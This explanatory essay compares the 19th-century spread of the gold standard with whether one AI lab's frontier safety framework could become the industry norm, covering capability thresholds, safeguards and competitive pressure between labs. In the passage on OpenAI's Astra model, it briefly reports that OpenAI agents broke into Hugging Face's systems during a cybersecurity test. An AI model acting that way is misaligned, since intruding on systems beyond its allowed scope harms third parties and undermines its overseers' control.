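# The spread of the gold standard, and what it suggests about one AI lab's safety standard becoming the industry norm

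## What are a monetary standard and an AI lab's safety framework?

The gold standard was a monetary system in which a currency could be exchanged for a fixed weight of gold. Britain was on it continuously from 1821 to 1914. For the first fifty years, most other large economies used silver, both gold and silver, or paper money. Germany switched to gold in 1871–73, several other European countries did the same within the decade, and by 1914 the system included countries as far apart as Japan and Argentina. Each government made the change by its own law, and no treaty required it.

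A frontier safety framework, which is a much newer idea, is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards must be in place if it finds them ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On its page about the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) describes its goal as offering an example that others might draw on when writing their own.

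Could one leading lab's safety framework become the industry norm because other labs are at a disadvantage if they don't follow it, much as countries came to be at a disadvantage if they stayed off gold? The analogy is loose in places, but it is appealing because the spread of gold is over and well recorded. We can see what drove it and then ask whether anything similar is happening among AI developers.

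### Gold, silver and both at once

A monetary standard defines a unit of currency. Under the gold standard, the law defined the dollar or the pound as a certain weight of pure gold, and two practices kept the market price of gold in line with that definition. Free coinage meant that anyone could bring any amount of gold to the mint and receive coin for it at a fixed price ("free" here means unlimited; there might still be a charge). Convertibility meant that anyone holding the government's or central bank's notes could exchange them for gold coin at that same price. If gold became cheaper in the market than at the mint, people sold it to the mint, which pushed the market price back up. If it became more expensive, they exchanged notes for coin and melted the coin down, which pushed the price back down.

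All this depended on people believing that the authorities would keep trading at the fixed price. The economist Lawrence H. Officer, in a survey of the gold standard for the economic history site EH.net, calls the credibility of that commitment the essence of a successful gold standard. Gold and silver coins made up only about a third of the money in eleven major countries in 1885, and 15 percent in 1913. The rest was paper and bank deposits, which were worth their face value in gold only as long as the authorities kept their promise. A government that stopped redeeming its notes had put the country on a paper standard, even if its laws said otherwise.

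A silver standard worked the same way, with silver in place of gold. Under bimetallism the mint coined both metals without limit, and the law fixed the value of gold in terms of silver. This mint ratio was 15.5 to 1 in France, but the market ratio could differ. Suppose an ounce of gold buys 16 ounces of silver in the market while the mint treats it as equal to 15.5. A dealer can then sell the gold for silver, take the 16 ounces to the mint, and get more legal money than the gold would have made. As dealers do this, gold coin drops out of use, leaving the country with only one metal in circulation. Officer notes that this was the usual outcome.

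It also explains a detail of how he decides which countries to count. He counts a country as on gold only if gold is the main metal in actual use, notes are convertible, and the law limits silver's coinage or legal-tender status. Restricting silver was therefore as much a part of joining the gold standard as adopting gold was.

### What countries gained by sharing a metal

Once two currencies were each defined as a fixed weight of gold, the exchange rate between them was nearly fixed too. A pound contained 4.8665635 times as much gold as a dollar, so the "mint parity" was $4.8665635 to the pound. The market rate could differ from parity by no more than the cost of shipping gold.

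An American importer in the 1880s who owed pounds in London could buy them from a bank, or could buy gold at home, ship it across the Atlantic and exchange it for pounds there. Officer estimates that freight, insurance, packing, lost interest and other shipping expenses came to about 0.66 percent, so a pound obtained this way cost roughly $4.90, and nobody had reason to pay a bank more. Shipping gold the other way cost about 0.71 percent, so nobody selling pounds had reason to accept less than about $4.83. Economists call these two limits the gold points.

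The band narrowed as shipping improved, from 1.37 percent of parity in the 1880s to 1.09 percent just before the First World War. Between Britain and either France or Germany it was even narrower, at around 0.8 percent. The band held only while both governments kept their fixed gold price and let gold cross their borders freely.

This meant that an exporter who sold goods to another gold country on three months' credit knew to within about one percent what the payment would be worth on arrival. An exporter in a gold country selling to a silver country could not know this, because the exchange rate moved with the market price of silver in gold, and shipping gold could not limit how far it moved. The exporter had to carry that risk or pay somebody else to. A country's gain from adopting gold therefore depended on which standard its trading partners used, and a country whose neighbours were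 all on silver might well do better to stay on silver.

### The parts of a safety framework

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the frameworks as having an "if-then" structure: if a model proves to have a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place before training it further or releasing it. This structure has four parts: a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard, and a rule for what happens when the safeguard is missing.

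OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all four, and they were put to use in 2026. The framework covers three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI systems improving themselves), each with a "High" and a "Critical" level. It addresses only very large harms, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

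A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI starts with automated benchmarks and sets in advance the scores that would raise concern. If the results leave doubt, experts look more closely. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what an attacker could get out of it, and they treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the findings and recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee provides oversight.

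At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, because a model able to break into hardened systems could do damage from inside the company. It must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Other OpenAI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks in response.

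The safeguards were burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, put the computing needed for the new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing being monitored. At that point the company was still holding back its largest planned training run. It restarted a large run on 28 August.

Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for attacking known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, during which Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it took over a computer through a hardened web browser. OpenAI judged its new protections sufficient and released the model on 3 September, limiting the most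 advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company accepted that the limits would also hinder some legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI's framework had some binding force. A binding commitment, as distinct from a promise to publish or to test, is one that can stop or delay a lab's training or release. OpenAI had put the threshold in writing more than a year before a model met it, and it delayed parts of the development and release of a flagship product while it built protections. But the two-week training stop followed the Hugging Face break-in rather than the threshold, and after the stop OpenAI continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. OpenAI also set the threshold and decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, whereas a holder of banknotes in 1880 could check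 the Bank of England's promise by asking for gold at the counter.

Other thresholds are harder to test. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is met if AI contributions to research double the pace of progress. No benchmark run on a single model can show whether that has happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), citing the company's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

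### How a standard takes hold

Some standards are set by law, such as which side of the road to drive on. A de facto standard is a practice that most people or countries follow without a law or treaty requiring it, like the QWERTY layout on English-language keyboards. The gold standard was a legal standard within each country and a de facto one between countries.

Safety frameworks are now in a similar position. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but leaves them to describe their own thresholds. Any agreement on what goes into a framework would therefore be de facto for now. De facto practice can later become law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, says that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the California law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

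De facto standards can spread through network effects, meaning that a standard becomes more valuable to each user as more of those they deal with use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless to the first person who installs it but hard to do without once all their friends have it. Similarly, the gold standard became more valuable to the exporter as more of his customers' countries adopted it.

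A size effect is the extra influence of a large adopter, whose choice affects many others at once. When the biggest supermarket chain in a region insists on one size of delivery crate, its suppliers buy that crate, even if they have no dealings with each other. Officer gives size a large role in the spread of the gold standard. He describes Britain as indispensable to that spread, and says that Britain, France, Germany and the United States attracted other countries to the system. The two effects are easy to confuse because a large economy is usually also an important trading partner.

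Lock-in is a state in which anyone who leaves a standard on their own is worse off than if they had stayed, even if another standard would serve everyone better. For example, if someone designed a faster keyboard, a typist who learned it would be slow on every other machine in the office.

### What the analogy needs

One lab's framework can spread as gold did only if other labs gain by matching it. The analogy is weakest here, because a country gained by sharing its trading partners' standard, while a lab may lose business by adopting a safety measure its rivals skip. Developers worry about this. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a company holding to a fixed level of acceptable risk could put itself at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection,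 provided that it admits the change publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic goes further by separating what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it now says it cannot commit to doing the second on its own.

A standard must also be hard to leave. This was only partly true of gold. In Officer's list of dates, Britain, France, Germany and the United States joined in the nineteenth century and stayed on gold until the First World War, but Argentina joined three separate times, Italy stayed for ten years and Chile for three. A lab can leave its safety framework by editing a document. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. In the first, it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in the version of February 2026,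 it gave up its commitment to meet a fixed safety bar whatever competitors did.

The leader's size also has to matter. Size has no obvious meaning for an AI lab. It could be revenue, share of business customers, or having the most capable model. Size is also not enough by itself. Britain had the currency at the centre of the system, but for half a century few other large economies joined it on gold.

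## Why did few countries follow Britain onto gold before 1870?

Britain moved onto gold largely through a mistake about silver. When Parliament eventually made gold the legal standard, it was putting the country's own coinage in order, not trying to lead other countries onto gold.

### How Britain came to gold

In the early 1700s the English mint coined both gold and silver. The main gold coin, the guinea, passed for 21 shillings and sixpence in silver, making a pound of gold worth about 15.6 pounds of silver. In September 1717 Isaac Newton, then Master of the Mint, explained to the Treasury why silver coins were disappearing. His report, available as the Newton Project's *Response to an order to report on gold and silver coin*, put gold at 15 times the value of silver in France, about 12 times in India and only 9 or 10 times in China and Japan. A merchant paying a debt abroad therefore did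 better to send silver than gold, by almost four percent at the French ratio.

Newton calculated that the guinea would have to fall by 10 or 12 pence to match the rest of Europe. He suggested taking off sixpence first and seeing what happened. The government set the guinea at 21 shillings and made no further cut, which left gold worth about 15.2 times its weight in silver, still above the French ratio. Newton had expected gold to fall further by itself, because people would start charging a premium for scarce silver. But the guinea stayed at 21 shillings and silver kept leaving the country. *The recoinage and exchange of 1816-17* (Clancy, 1999) puts the mint's output of silver coin at £22.5 million in the seventeenth century and less than £1 million in the eighteenth. Many of the remaining silver coins wore down to blank discs.

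Later governments protected the shift to gold that Newton had caused by accident. In 1774 Parliament ruled that nobody had to accept more than £25 in silver coin except by weight. The law's immediate purpose was to keep out underweight silver from abroad, but Officer dates Britain's first full gold standard from it. In the same decade the government recoined the country's worn gold, though it had let the silver coins deteriorate for seventy years.

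The wars with France interrupted this. In 1797 the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold, and Britain spent the next 24 years on paper money. Lord Liverpool, who had led an official committee on the coinage, argued in an 1805 treatise for gold as the only standard, with silver as small change. Clancy attributes the timing of the reform to the end of the war and the Bank's need to prepare to redeem its notes again. Parliament's *A Bill, to provide for the New Silver Coinage* (1816) declared gold the "sole Standard Measure of Value". Silver became legal tender only for sums up to £2. The mint now made 66 shillings from a pound of silver instead of 62, so the coins were worth more as money than as metal and there was little reason to melt them.

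Luck played a part even in 1816. The government had meant to keep coining silver, for a charge, for anyone who brought it in, but this depended on a proclamation that it delayed. The economics book *Money* calls the resulting limit on silver coin a "happy accident". The Bank of England resumed payment in gold in 1821.

### The few that joined

As late as 1867, Britain and Portugal were the only European countries with a legal gold standard, as Russell notes in *International Monetary Conferences* (1898). Portugal, where the British pound was legal tender, had adopted gold in 1854. Officer's list of early adopters also includes the British colonies of Australia, from 1852, and Canada, from 1854. Argentina first adopted gold in 1867.

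The United States used mainly gold from 1834, when it raised its mint ratio of silver to gold from 15 to 16 and so overvalued gold, much as Britain had done. But its law still provided for both metals, and from 1861 to 1878 it used paper money that couldn't be converted into gold or silver.

Not all British colonies used gold either. India, the most important colony, used silver. In December 1864 its government made the British gold sovereign legal tender for ten rupees, but withdrew the measure four or five years later after finding that the coins sold for more than ten rupees.

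Changing metals was expensive, which helps explain why other countries were reluctant. In the 1830s the Munich economist Friedrich von Hermann listed the costs for the German states: melting the old silver, minting new gold, and buying gold at a price their own purchases would drive up. *Destabilizing the Global Monetary System* (Wiegand 2019) reports that this view prevailed, and the German currency treaties of 1837 and 1838 kept silver.

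Small change may also have been an obstacle. Gold coins are too valuable for buying bread, so a country on gold needs silver tokens for small purchases. These tokens are worth more than the metal in them, which attracts forgers. Some accounts credit Britain's steam-powered coin presses with solving this problem. *Steam, hot air and small change* disputes that, arguing from the private tokens used in Britain between 1787 and 1797 that good engraving and the regular withdrawal of worn coins mattered more. Either way, the problem of small change does not explain the later years, because the United States had turned its small silver into tokens by 1853 and Switzerland by 1860, and neither adopted a legal gold standard at the time.

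These costs would have mattered less if staying on silver had been expensive too. It wasn't, because of France.

### How France connected gold and silver

A French law of 1803 committed the mint to pay 200 francs for a kilogram of silver and 3,100 francs for a kilogram of gold, a ratio of 15.5 to 1. Bimetallism was inconvenient for the country that practised it, because whichever metal was worth more in the market than at the mint tended to drop out of use. But the trades that changed France's coinage also steadied the world price of gold in silver, which was very useful to other countries.

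Suppose new mines make gold so cheap that a kilogram buys only 15.0 kilograms of silver in the London market. A dealer takes a kilogram of gold to the Paris mint and gets 3,100 francs in gold coin. Gold and silver francs have the same legal value, so the dealer swaps these for 3,100 francs in silver coin, which contain 15.5 kilograms of silver. Sold in London at 15.0 to 1, that silver buys 15.5 ÷ 15.0 = 1.033 kilograms of gold, a gain of 3.3 percent before expenses. Each time dealers repeat the trade, they add to the demand for gold and the supply of silver in London, so the market ratio climbs back towards 15.5 and the profit disappears.

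If the price of gold rises instead, so that a kilogram buys 16 kilograms of silver, the trade reverses. The dealer collects 3,100 francs in French gold coin, melts it into a kilogram of gold and exchanges that for 16 kilograms of silver. The mint turns the silver into 3,200 francs, enough to obtain gold coin containing 1.032 kilograms of gold. France loses gold and gains silver, while the dealers' purchases of silver push the market ratio back down.

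If the market ratio is *m*, one round of the first trade multiplies the dealer's gold by 15.5/*m*, and one round of the second multiplies it by *m*/15.5. If a round costs 1 percent in minting, freight and lost interest, neither trade is profitable while *m* is between about 15.35 and 15.66. This band works like the gold points between two gold currencies, except that here one currency is gold and the other is silver.

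France could keep the market price of gold near 15.5 times that of silver only while it had enough coin of the metal that dealers wanted to take out. It held about 90 percent of the precious metal in all the bimetallic countries, according to estimates cited in *The Limits of Bimetallism* (Meissner 2015). Meissner describes France as the "buyer and seller of last resort" of both metals, and finds that the market ratio stayed close to 15.5 from about 1840.

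Russell gives the average price of gold as 15.81 times that of silver in the seventeen years before 1850 and 15.40 times in the seventeen years after. If a London customer owed a Berlin exporter the value of a kilogram of gold, the difference was 0.41 kilograms of silver, or less than 3 percent of the payment. The rate also moved within each period, and exchange rates between two gold countries stayed within a narrower band. Still, the risk was modest compared with what came later. After France stopped coining silver freely in the 1870s, silver lost about a fifth of its value in gold by the end of the decade.

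Flandreau (2004) concludes in *The Glitter of Gold* that the French system kept exchange rates stable across the world before the international gold standard existed. This undercuts the usual explanation that countries needed gold to get stable exchange rates, because for half a century they could have most of that benefit while keeping their silver.

France had both gold and silver coin around 1850 and in the mid-1860s, but the proportions changed. A history from the IMF puts gold at under 30 percent of French coin at the first date and over 85 percent at the second. Econlib's *France and the Latin Union*, a text from 1885, disputes that bimetallism worked so well, arguing that France never really had two metals in use, only silver until 1848 and then gold. Even so, it grants that France's switch from silver to gold acted as a "parachute" for the falling value of gold.

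### The gold discoveries

That switch followed the discovery of gold in California in 1848 and Australia in 1851, which raised world gold production about fivefold. Prominent economists expected gold to lose much of its value and cause inflation in the countries that used it. Michel Chevalier in France and Richard Cobden in England thought countries on gold should move to silver. In 1854, Prussia and other German states, influenced by this view, rejected an Austrian proposal for a common gold currency.

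Adolf Soetbeer, a self-taught economist in Hamburg, disagreed. In 1852 he predicted that France would take in the new gold and give up silver, and that gold would not fall far below 15.5 as long as France had silver left. He was right, but his reasoning also implied that the arrangement might end if the silver ran out. Dealers would then have no silver to take from France in exchange for gold, so the market ratio could move freely and the silver countries would no longer have a nearly fixed exchange rate with Britain.

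By 1861 Soetbeer was urging Germany to adopt gold before other countries did and left it holding unwanted silver. Wiegand has reconstructed the forecasts someone could have made in the late 1860s, and finds that gold might well have driven the last silver out of France within 12 to 15 years. This danger would have passed, because gold output then declined and silver output soared, but hardly anyone at the time expected this. The worry made gold more attractive in Germany, though the German states still took only preliminary steps towards it.

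### A currency union around the franc

Some of France's neighbours sought a shared coinage in the 1860s, and they built it around the franc rather than the pound. Belgium, Switzerland and Italy already used coins on the French pattern, but in the 1850s their small silver coins began to disappear because they were worth more melted down. In 1860 Switzerland reduced the silver content of its small coins from 90 to 80 percent. These coins then crossed the border and displaced French ones, until in 1864 the French government barred its public offices from accepting the Swiss coins.

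In December 1865 the four countries signed the treaty that created the Latin Monetary Union. They agreed to mint matching coins and accept one another's. Small silver coins became tokens of 83.5 percent silver, and each country could issue no more than six francs' worth per inhabitant. The five-franc silver piece kept its full weight, and anyone could still have silver minted into it at 15.5 to 1. The Papal States joined in 1866, and Greece and Romania early in 1867.

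France's three partners had wanted to adopt gold alone. The French delegates called the idea logical but "premature". Russell suspects that Napoleon III was saving the concession for later bargaining, while the 1885 account mentions the reported influence of the Bank of France and the Rothschild banking family. France, the largest member, kept the others on both metals, although they had already created the token silver coins that a gold standard requires.

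### The Paris conference of 1867

Napoleon III then invited other countries to agree on a common coinage. Delegates from twenty states met in Paris in June 1867, during the Universal Exposition. They unanimously rejected a silver standard, and every state except the Netherlands voted for gold, on the condition that each could keep silver for the time being. The Dutch delegate Mees, president of the Bank of the Netherlands, objected that if everyone adopted gold, silver would be used only for small change and gold would rise in value.

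The common coinage was to be based on the French system, with a gold five-franc piece as its unit. Britain would have had to reduce the gold in the pound by about two pence' worth, and the United States to reduce the gold in the dollar by about 3.5 percent. The American delegate was enthusiastic, but the British delegates said they had come to listen and report. They explained that they had voted for gold because Britain already used it, and that their government saw no reason to take the lead in changing a coinage that worked. Britain, the one large country legally on gold, therefore made no effort to recruit the others.

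The vote was not binding, and the countries that mattered most had reasons to wait. If France gave up bimetallism, the value of silver would drop and France would take a loss on its own silver coins. The German states could adopt gold only by exchanging their silver for it, and only France could buy that much silver. The IMF history describes the resulting standoff. A German switch would flood France with silver, and France might then close its mint to silver, leaving Germany unable to sell the rest at the old price. The Prussian delegate voted for gold in principle but could not say when or how Prussia would adopt it.

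By this time most governments represented in Paris preferred gold, and Britain had been using it for decades, but most countries had not yet switched. The French mint let silver countries trade with Britain at fairly steady exchange rates, so they gained little by switching, and even moderate costs put them off. The costs of changing metals and the German states' fear of being stranded also mattered. But the French mint's role shows that a leader's dominance does little to make others copy it when they can deal with it on good terms anyway. Rival AI labs would be in a similar position if customers and regulators accepted their different safeguards as good enough.

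Several delegates in Paris also indicated that their countries' decisions depended on what other countries did. Portugal's said that Britain would have to change its coins first. Norway's explained that Norway and Sweden traded mainly with Germany, especially Hamburg, and that their decision would depend on the north German states. One of the Dutch delegates expected that the Netherlands would have to go along with any agreement its neighbours reached.

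## Why did so many countries follow after Germany moved?

The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 ended the standoff that had kept the German states on silver. France could have blocked a German switch by closing its mint to silver, but its defeat left it unable to do so for a while. Germany used that time to switch to gold. France then limited its silver coinage, and by the end of the decade all the leading industrial economies were on gold.

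### Germany's reform

In September 1870, after the capture of Napoleon III, the banker and liberal politician Ludwig Bamberger met Rudolf Delbrück in Alsace. Bismarck left most monetary questions to Delbrück. Both men supported a gold currency, and Wiegand cites a later account in which they agreed that "now we will also make the gold currency".

Under the peace treaty of 10 May 1871, German troops would leave only once France had paid an indemnity of more than 20 percent of its GDP. France could pay partly in silver coin, so in Wiegand's view it would have damaged its own ability to pay if it had stopped supporting the price of silver. Flandreau and Oosterlinck (2011), in *Was the Emergence of the International Gold Standard Expected?*, describe the indemnity as payable mostly in sterling. If so, France's ability to pay depended less on the silver price, but France still had other reasons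 not to obstruct Germany while German troops occupied it.

On 3 July 1871 the Berlin mint stopped coining silver, so that nobody could add to the silver coinage the German government planned to withdraw. A few weeks later the government began buying gold in London. In early December the Reichstag, the national parliament, authorised gold coins that valued gold at 15.5 times silver by weight, but it did not yet say whether silver coins would remain full legal tender.

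From early 1872 the government put the new coins into circulation by spending the indemnity, much of it on repaying the German states' debts and on the military. Because the government did not withdraw silver coins first, the total amount of coin in the country jumped, which fed a short boom. In July 1873 a second law defined the new currency, the mark, in gold alone.

Most of the old silver was still there. Bamberger had written in 1871 that the difficulty was "where to put the silver", not where to find the gold. *The Geography of the Gold Standard* (Eichengreen and Flandreau, 1994) puts French and German silver in the early 1870s at about 3 billion francs, or six to ten times the world's yearly supply of new silver. Selling silver on that scale drives down its price.

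### Why Germany chose gold

The usual explanation for the timing is that the indemnity gave Germany the means to buy gold. Wiegand finds this unconvincing, because other countries had changed metals without first buying the new one. The United States did so in 1834 by changing its mint ratio. When the Netherlands moved from gold to silver in 1847, it gave people paper certificates for their gold coins, sold the gold for silver, and bought the certificates back with new silver coins.

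The North German Confederation, founded in 1867 with three-quarters of the later empire's population, already had authority over currency and employed the same senior officials, so the Germans did not have to wait for unification to adopt gold. Business opinion was favourable too. Wiegand (2022), in *Pictures of a Revolution*, found from the minutes of the national assembly of chambers of commerce that in 1868 its delegates voted 75 to 37 for a currency based exclusively on gold, rejecting a wording that left room for bimetallism. The obstacle was that the reformers could not rely on France to keep buying silver while they sold it.

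Wiegand argues that Germany adopted gold pre-emptively, for fear of being left on silver, whereas earlier historians had attributed the reform to a liberal attachment to gold or found no rational basis for it. In 1869 Soetbeer, the Hamburg economist who had been urging a switch since 1861, warned that if Britain, France and the United States all paid in gold, silver would be a mere commodity to them, and every change in its price would disturb Germany's exchange rates. John Prince Smith, head of the German economists' association, added that the longer Germany waited, the more it would cost to leave silver.

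This explains why Germany wanted to leave silver, but it could have joined France in using both metals, as Prince Smith preferred. Wiegand treats the choice as a game in which Germany moves first and France responds after paying the indemnity:

| Germany's choice | If France keeps coining both metals | If France changes to gold |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | Steady exchange rates with the main economies | Germany is cut off on silver |
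| Both metals | Steady exchange rates | Gold drains out of Germany, leaving it on silver in practice |
| Gold | Steady exchange rates | Steady exchange rates with other gold countries, but a loss on German silver |

The middle row matters most. Germany had too little coin to hold the gold price of silver steady by itself, so bimetallism would have been safe only with long-term French cooperation, which was hard to imagine just after the two countries had fought a war. Gold was about as good as bimetallism if France cooperated and much better if it didn't.

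Wiegand compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each protect themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is a little loose, because in the standard version each side gains by defecting even when the other cooperates, whereas Germany had little to gain from gold if it could rely on France to cooperate. Wiegand is also unsure whether France would have preferred a joint bimetallic system to both countries using gold.

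According to Wiegand's own reconstruction, the danger that gold would drive the last silver out of France was already receding in the early 1870s. By the time the Reichstag passed the final law in July 1873, distrust of France was probably a better reason for choosing gold than the old forecasts were.

### France limits silver coinage

The treaty and a later agreement had set the final payment of the indemnity for March 1875, but two very large bond issues allowed France to make it on 5 September 1873, eighteen months early. The next day the French government limited silver coinage to 280,000 francs a day, and on 19 November it lowered the limit to 150,000. That allowed the mints to take in at most about 55 million francs' worth of silver a year, less than 2 percent of the silver France and Germany held between them. Delbrück told the Reichstag later that year that Germany would have acted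 differently had it known six months earlier that France would finish paying so soon.

The Paris mint had held up the price of silver by buying any amount. Once it rationed its purchases, a dealer with a large stock had to wait or sell at the market price.

France's reasons for doing this are still uncertain. It had lived with changing proportions of gold and silver for decades, and ending the system was bound to disrupt its trade with silver countries. Flandreau (1996) argues in *The French Crime of 1873* that political and historical factors were decisive. As Wiegand summarises the argument, France wanted to make Germany's reform more expensive, partly in revenge and partly in the hope that Germany would reconsider.

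Wiegand (2023) finds another explanation, by the economist François Velde, intriguing. France could have absorbed Germany's silver, but American mines were producing more every year and other countries might also sell theirs. France now risked being left with a metal that the other advanced economies no longer wanted, as Germany had feared in the 1860s.

In Wiegand's simulations, silver made up about 17 percent of French coin at the end of 1873, and Germany's reform alone would have raised that to about 47 percent if France had kept coining silver freely. A one-fifth fall in silver's value, roughly what happened by the end of the decade, would then have reduced the total value of French coin by 9.4 percent rather than 3.4 percent. If France expected to abandon silver eventually, it was cheaper to do so before the German coins arrived. Wiegand calls this account of French motives speculative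 and says it needs archival support.

The official statements fit either reading. In January 1874 the finance minister, Magne, told the French delegates to a Latin Monetary Union conference that the limit was "a purely prudential measure" meant to protect bimetallism from German sales. French officials kept calling it temporary for the next two years. The French public was less sure, and people took their silver coins, especially foreign ones, in growing numbers to the Bank of France, which would then bear the loss if silver stopped being money.

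### How each exit put pressure on the rest

Germany's silver sales were a problem mainly for countries that still coined silver freely at the old price. When France rationed its purchases, silver had to go to other open mints or sell for less. A government with an open mint could accept the metal its neighbours were discarding or close the mint. Each closure removed a buyer from the market and was likely to push the price down further, leaving the countries still on silver with a larger inflow and a larger loss on the coins they already had.

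Governments were therefore under pressure because the value of the metal they held depended on what other governments did. AI labs face no obvious equivalent, since a lab that adopts a safeguard does not reduce the value of something its rivals already own.

The Scandinavian countries were among the first to leave silver, following Germany's lead as Norway's delegate had indicated in 1867. Eichengreen and Flandreau explain that once Germany announced its plans, Denmark, Norway and Sweden could move even faster than Germany because their silver was mostly in the vaults of their central banks. The banks could exchange it for gold without having to collect coins from the public. They also held so little that selling it hardly affected silver's price. The three countries' combined coin came to about 1 percent of the amount in France and the other bimetallic countries.

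The Netherlands was more hesitant. It suspended silver coinage in 1873 but did not authorise gold coinage until 1875. In the meantime, its currency could not be converted into either metal, while the government waited to see whether France and Germany would reach an agreement. Flandreau and Oosterlinck use this case to argue against the common description of the 1870s as a "scramble for gold". The Dutch had stopped coining silver but could still have gone back to it.

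The Latin Monetary Union had a different problem. Its treaty obliged each member's treasury to accept the others' coins at face value. Once private citizens could no longer have silver coined freely, governments could buy silver at a market price below the coins' face value, coin it, and keep the difference, while some of the coins ended up in neighbouring countries. At the January 1874 conference, the Italian delegates said they had no wish to limit their minting. The Bank of France, a private company and so not bound by the treaty, threatened to refuse foreign coins, and the members agreed to quotas.

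Annual limits followed, until a French law of 5 August 1876 ended the minting of silver. France persuaded the rest of the union to do the same that year. The existing coins remained legal tender, so French ministers could still claim the country was bimetallic in principle, but the mint no longer supported the price of silver.

Even a country that was not ready for gold had to protect itself from the silver that others no longer wanted. Austria-Hungary stopped free silver coinage in 1879 without adopting gold. Its paper money had been worth less than the silver coins it was supposed to represent, but by 1879 silver had become so cheap that a paper gulden was worth as much as the silver in a gulden coin. People would now have had a reason to bring silver to the mint, so the government closed it to them to prevent inflation.

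Germany also took a loss on its silver. Its central bank, the Reichsbank, sold into a falling market until 1879, when its president halted the sales with Bismarck's backing. By then the bank had sold little more than half the stock.

### The American act of 1873

In early 1873 the US Congress passed a coinage act that ended the free minting of silver dollars. The United States was still on paper money, so the act had no immediate effect. But it meant that when the government began redeeming its notes again in 1879, it would do so in gold.

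As silver fell in price, its supporters began calling the act the "Crime of 1873" and accused its sponsors of hiding their purpose from Congress. A more innocent explanation is that the act abolished a coin few people wanted to mint. The American mint had undervalued silver since 1834, so owners could get more for it elsewhere. Flandreau and Oosterlinck, drawing on the economist Milton Friedman's work, note that the act went largely unnoticed for a long time because the country was using paper money that could not be exchanged for gold or silver.

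The United States' adoption of gold mattered more for its consequences than for its motive. Friedman estimated that keeping bimetallism there would have helped to steady the price of silver in the 1880s. *Following the yellow brick road* (Velde, 2002) notes that some writers consider the country's adoption of gold a mistake and others consider it inevitable. Opinion on the decade as a whole is divided in the same way.

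### Was bimetallism bound to fail?

The older view is that bimetallism was always unstable, because a small change in the market price of gold relative to silver could drive one metal out of circulation entirely. On this view, new silver from Nevada in the 1860s and Germany's silver sales in the 1870s made the system unsustainable. Silver was also bulkier than gold, and so less suitable for a growing volume of international payments.

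In the 1880s, when bimetallists were blaming Germany for the fall in silver's price, Soetbeer replied that France had already decided in the late 1860s to move to gold and that only the Franco-Prussian War had delayed it. But France had not acted on the Paris vote of 1867.

Flandreau disputes the older view on almost every point. He built a model of the world's demand for gold and silver and found that neither the new mines nor Germany's sales were large enough to exhaust French gold. He also found that the main cost of shipping precious metal was insurance, which depended on its value rather than its weight, so silver's bulk mattered less than it seemed. In his account, bimetallism ended because France and Germany failed to cooperate, and it could have survived if they had.

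Even if a model shows that France had enough gold, people at the time may not have believed it, so Flandreau and Oosterlinck looked at what investors expected. They compared the yields on two kinds of Indian government bond in each quarter from 1860 to 1889. One kind was payable in sterling, which was on gold, and the other in silver rupees. The same government, backed by Britain, owed both debts, so a difference in yield mainly reflected the risk that silver would fall against gold.

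From 1864 to the end of 1874, investors asked for only about 0.2 percentage points more on the rupee bonds. The gap did not widen when Germany began its move to gold in 1871. A statistical test for a lasting change in the gap dates it to the last quarter of 1874, more than a year after France first limited its coinage. The gap then grew, averaging 0.7 percentage points between 1875 and 1892 according to earlier figures by the economist Irving Fisher.

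Some of the small early gap was probably compensation for the rupee bonds being harder to trade in London, so investors may have been even less worried about silver than the gap alone would indicate. The small gap is good evidence against the idea that everyone could see the end of bimetallism coming, but weaker evidence that the system would have lasted, because investors can be wrong. Wiegand suggests that they looked at the damage France would do to its economy by leaving bimetallism and overlooked the French treasury's narrower interest in leaving while it still had little silver.

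### When could France no longer go back?

France presented its limit as temporary, and Meissner's 2015 paper tried to calculate how long France could still have reversed it. In effect, the paper tried to measure lock-in by finding the point at which so many other countries had left silver that France could not have restored the old system.

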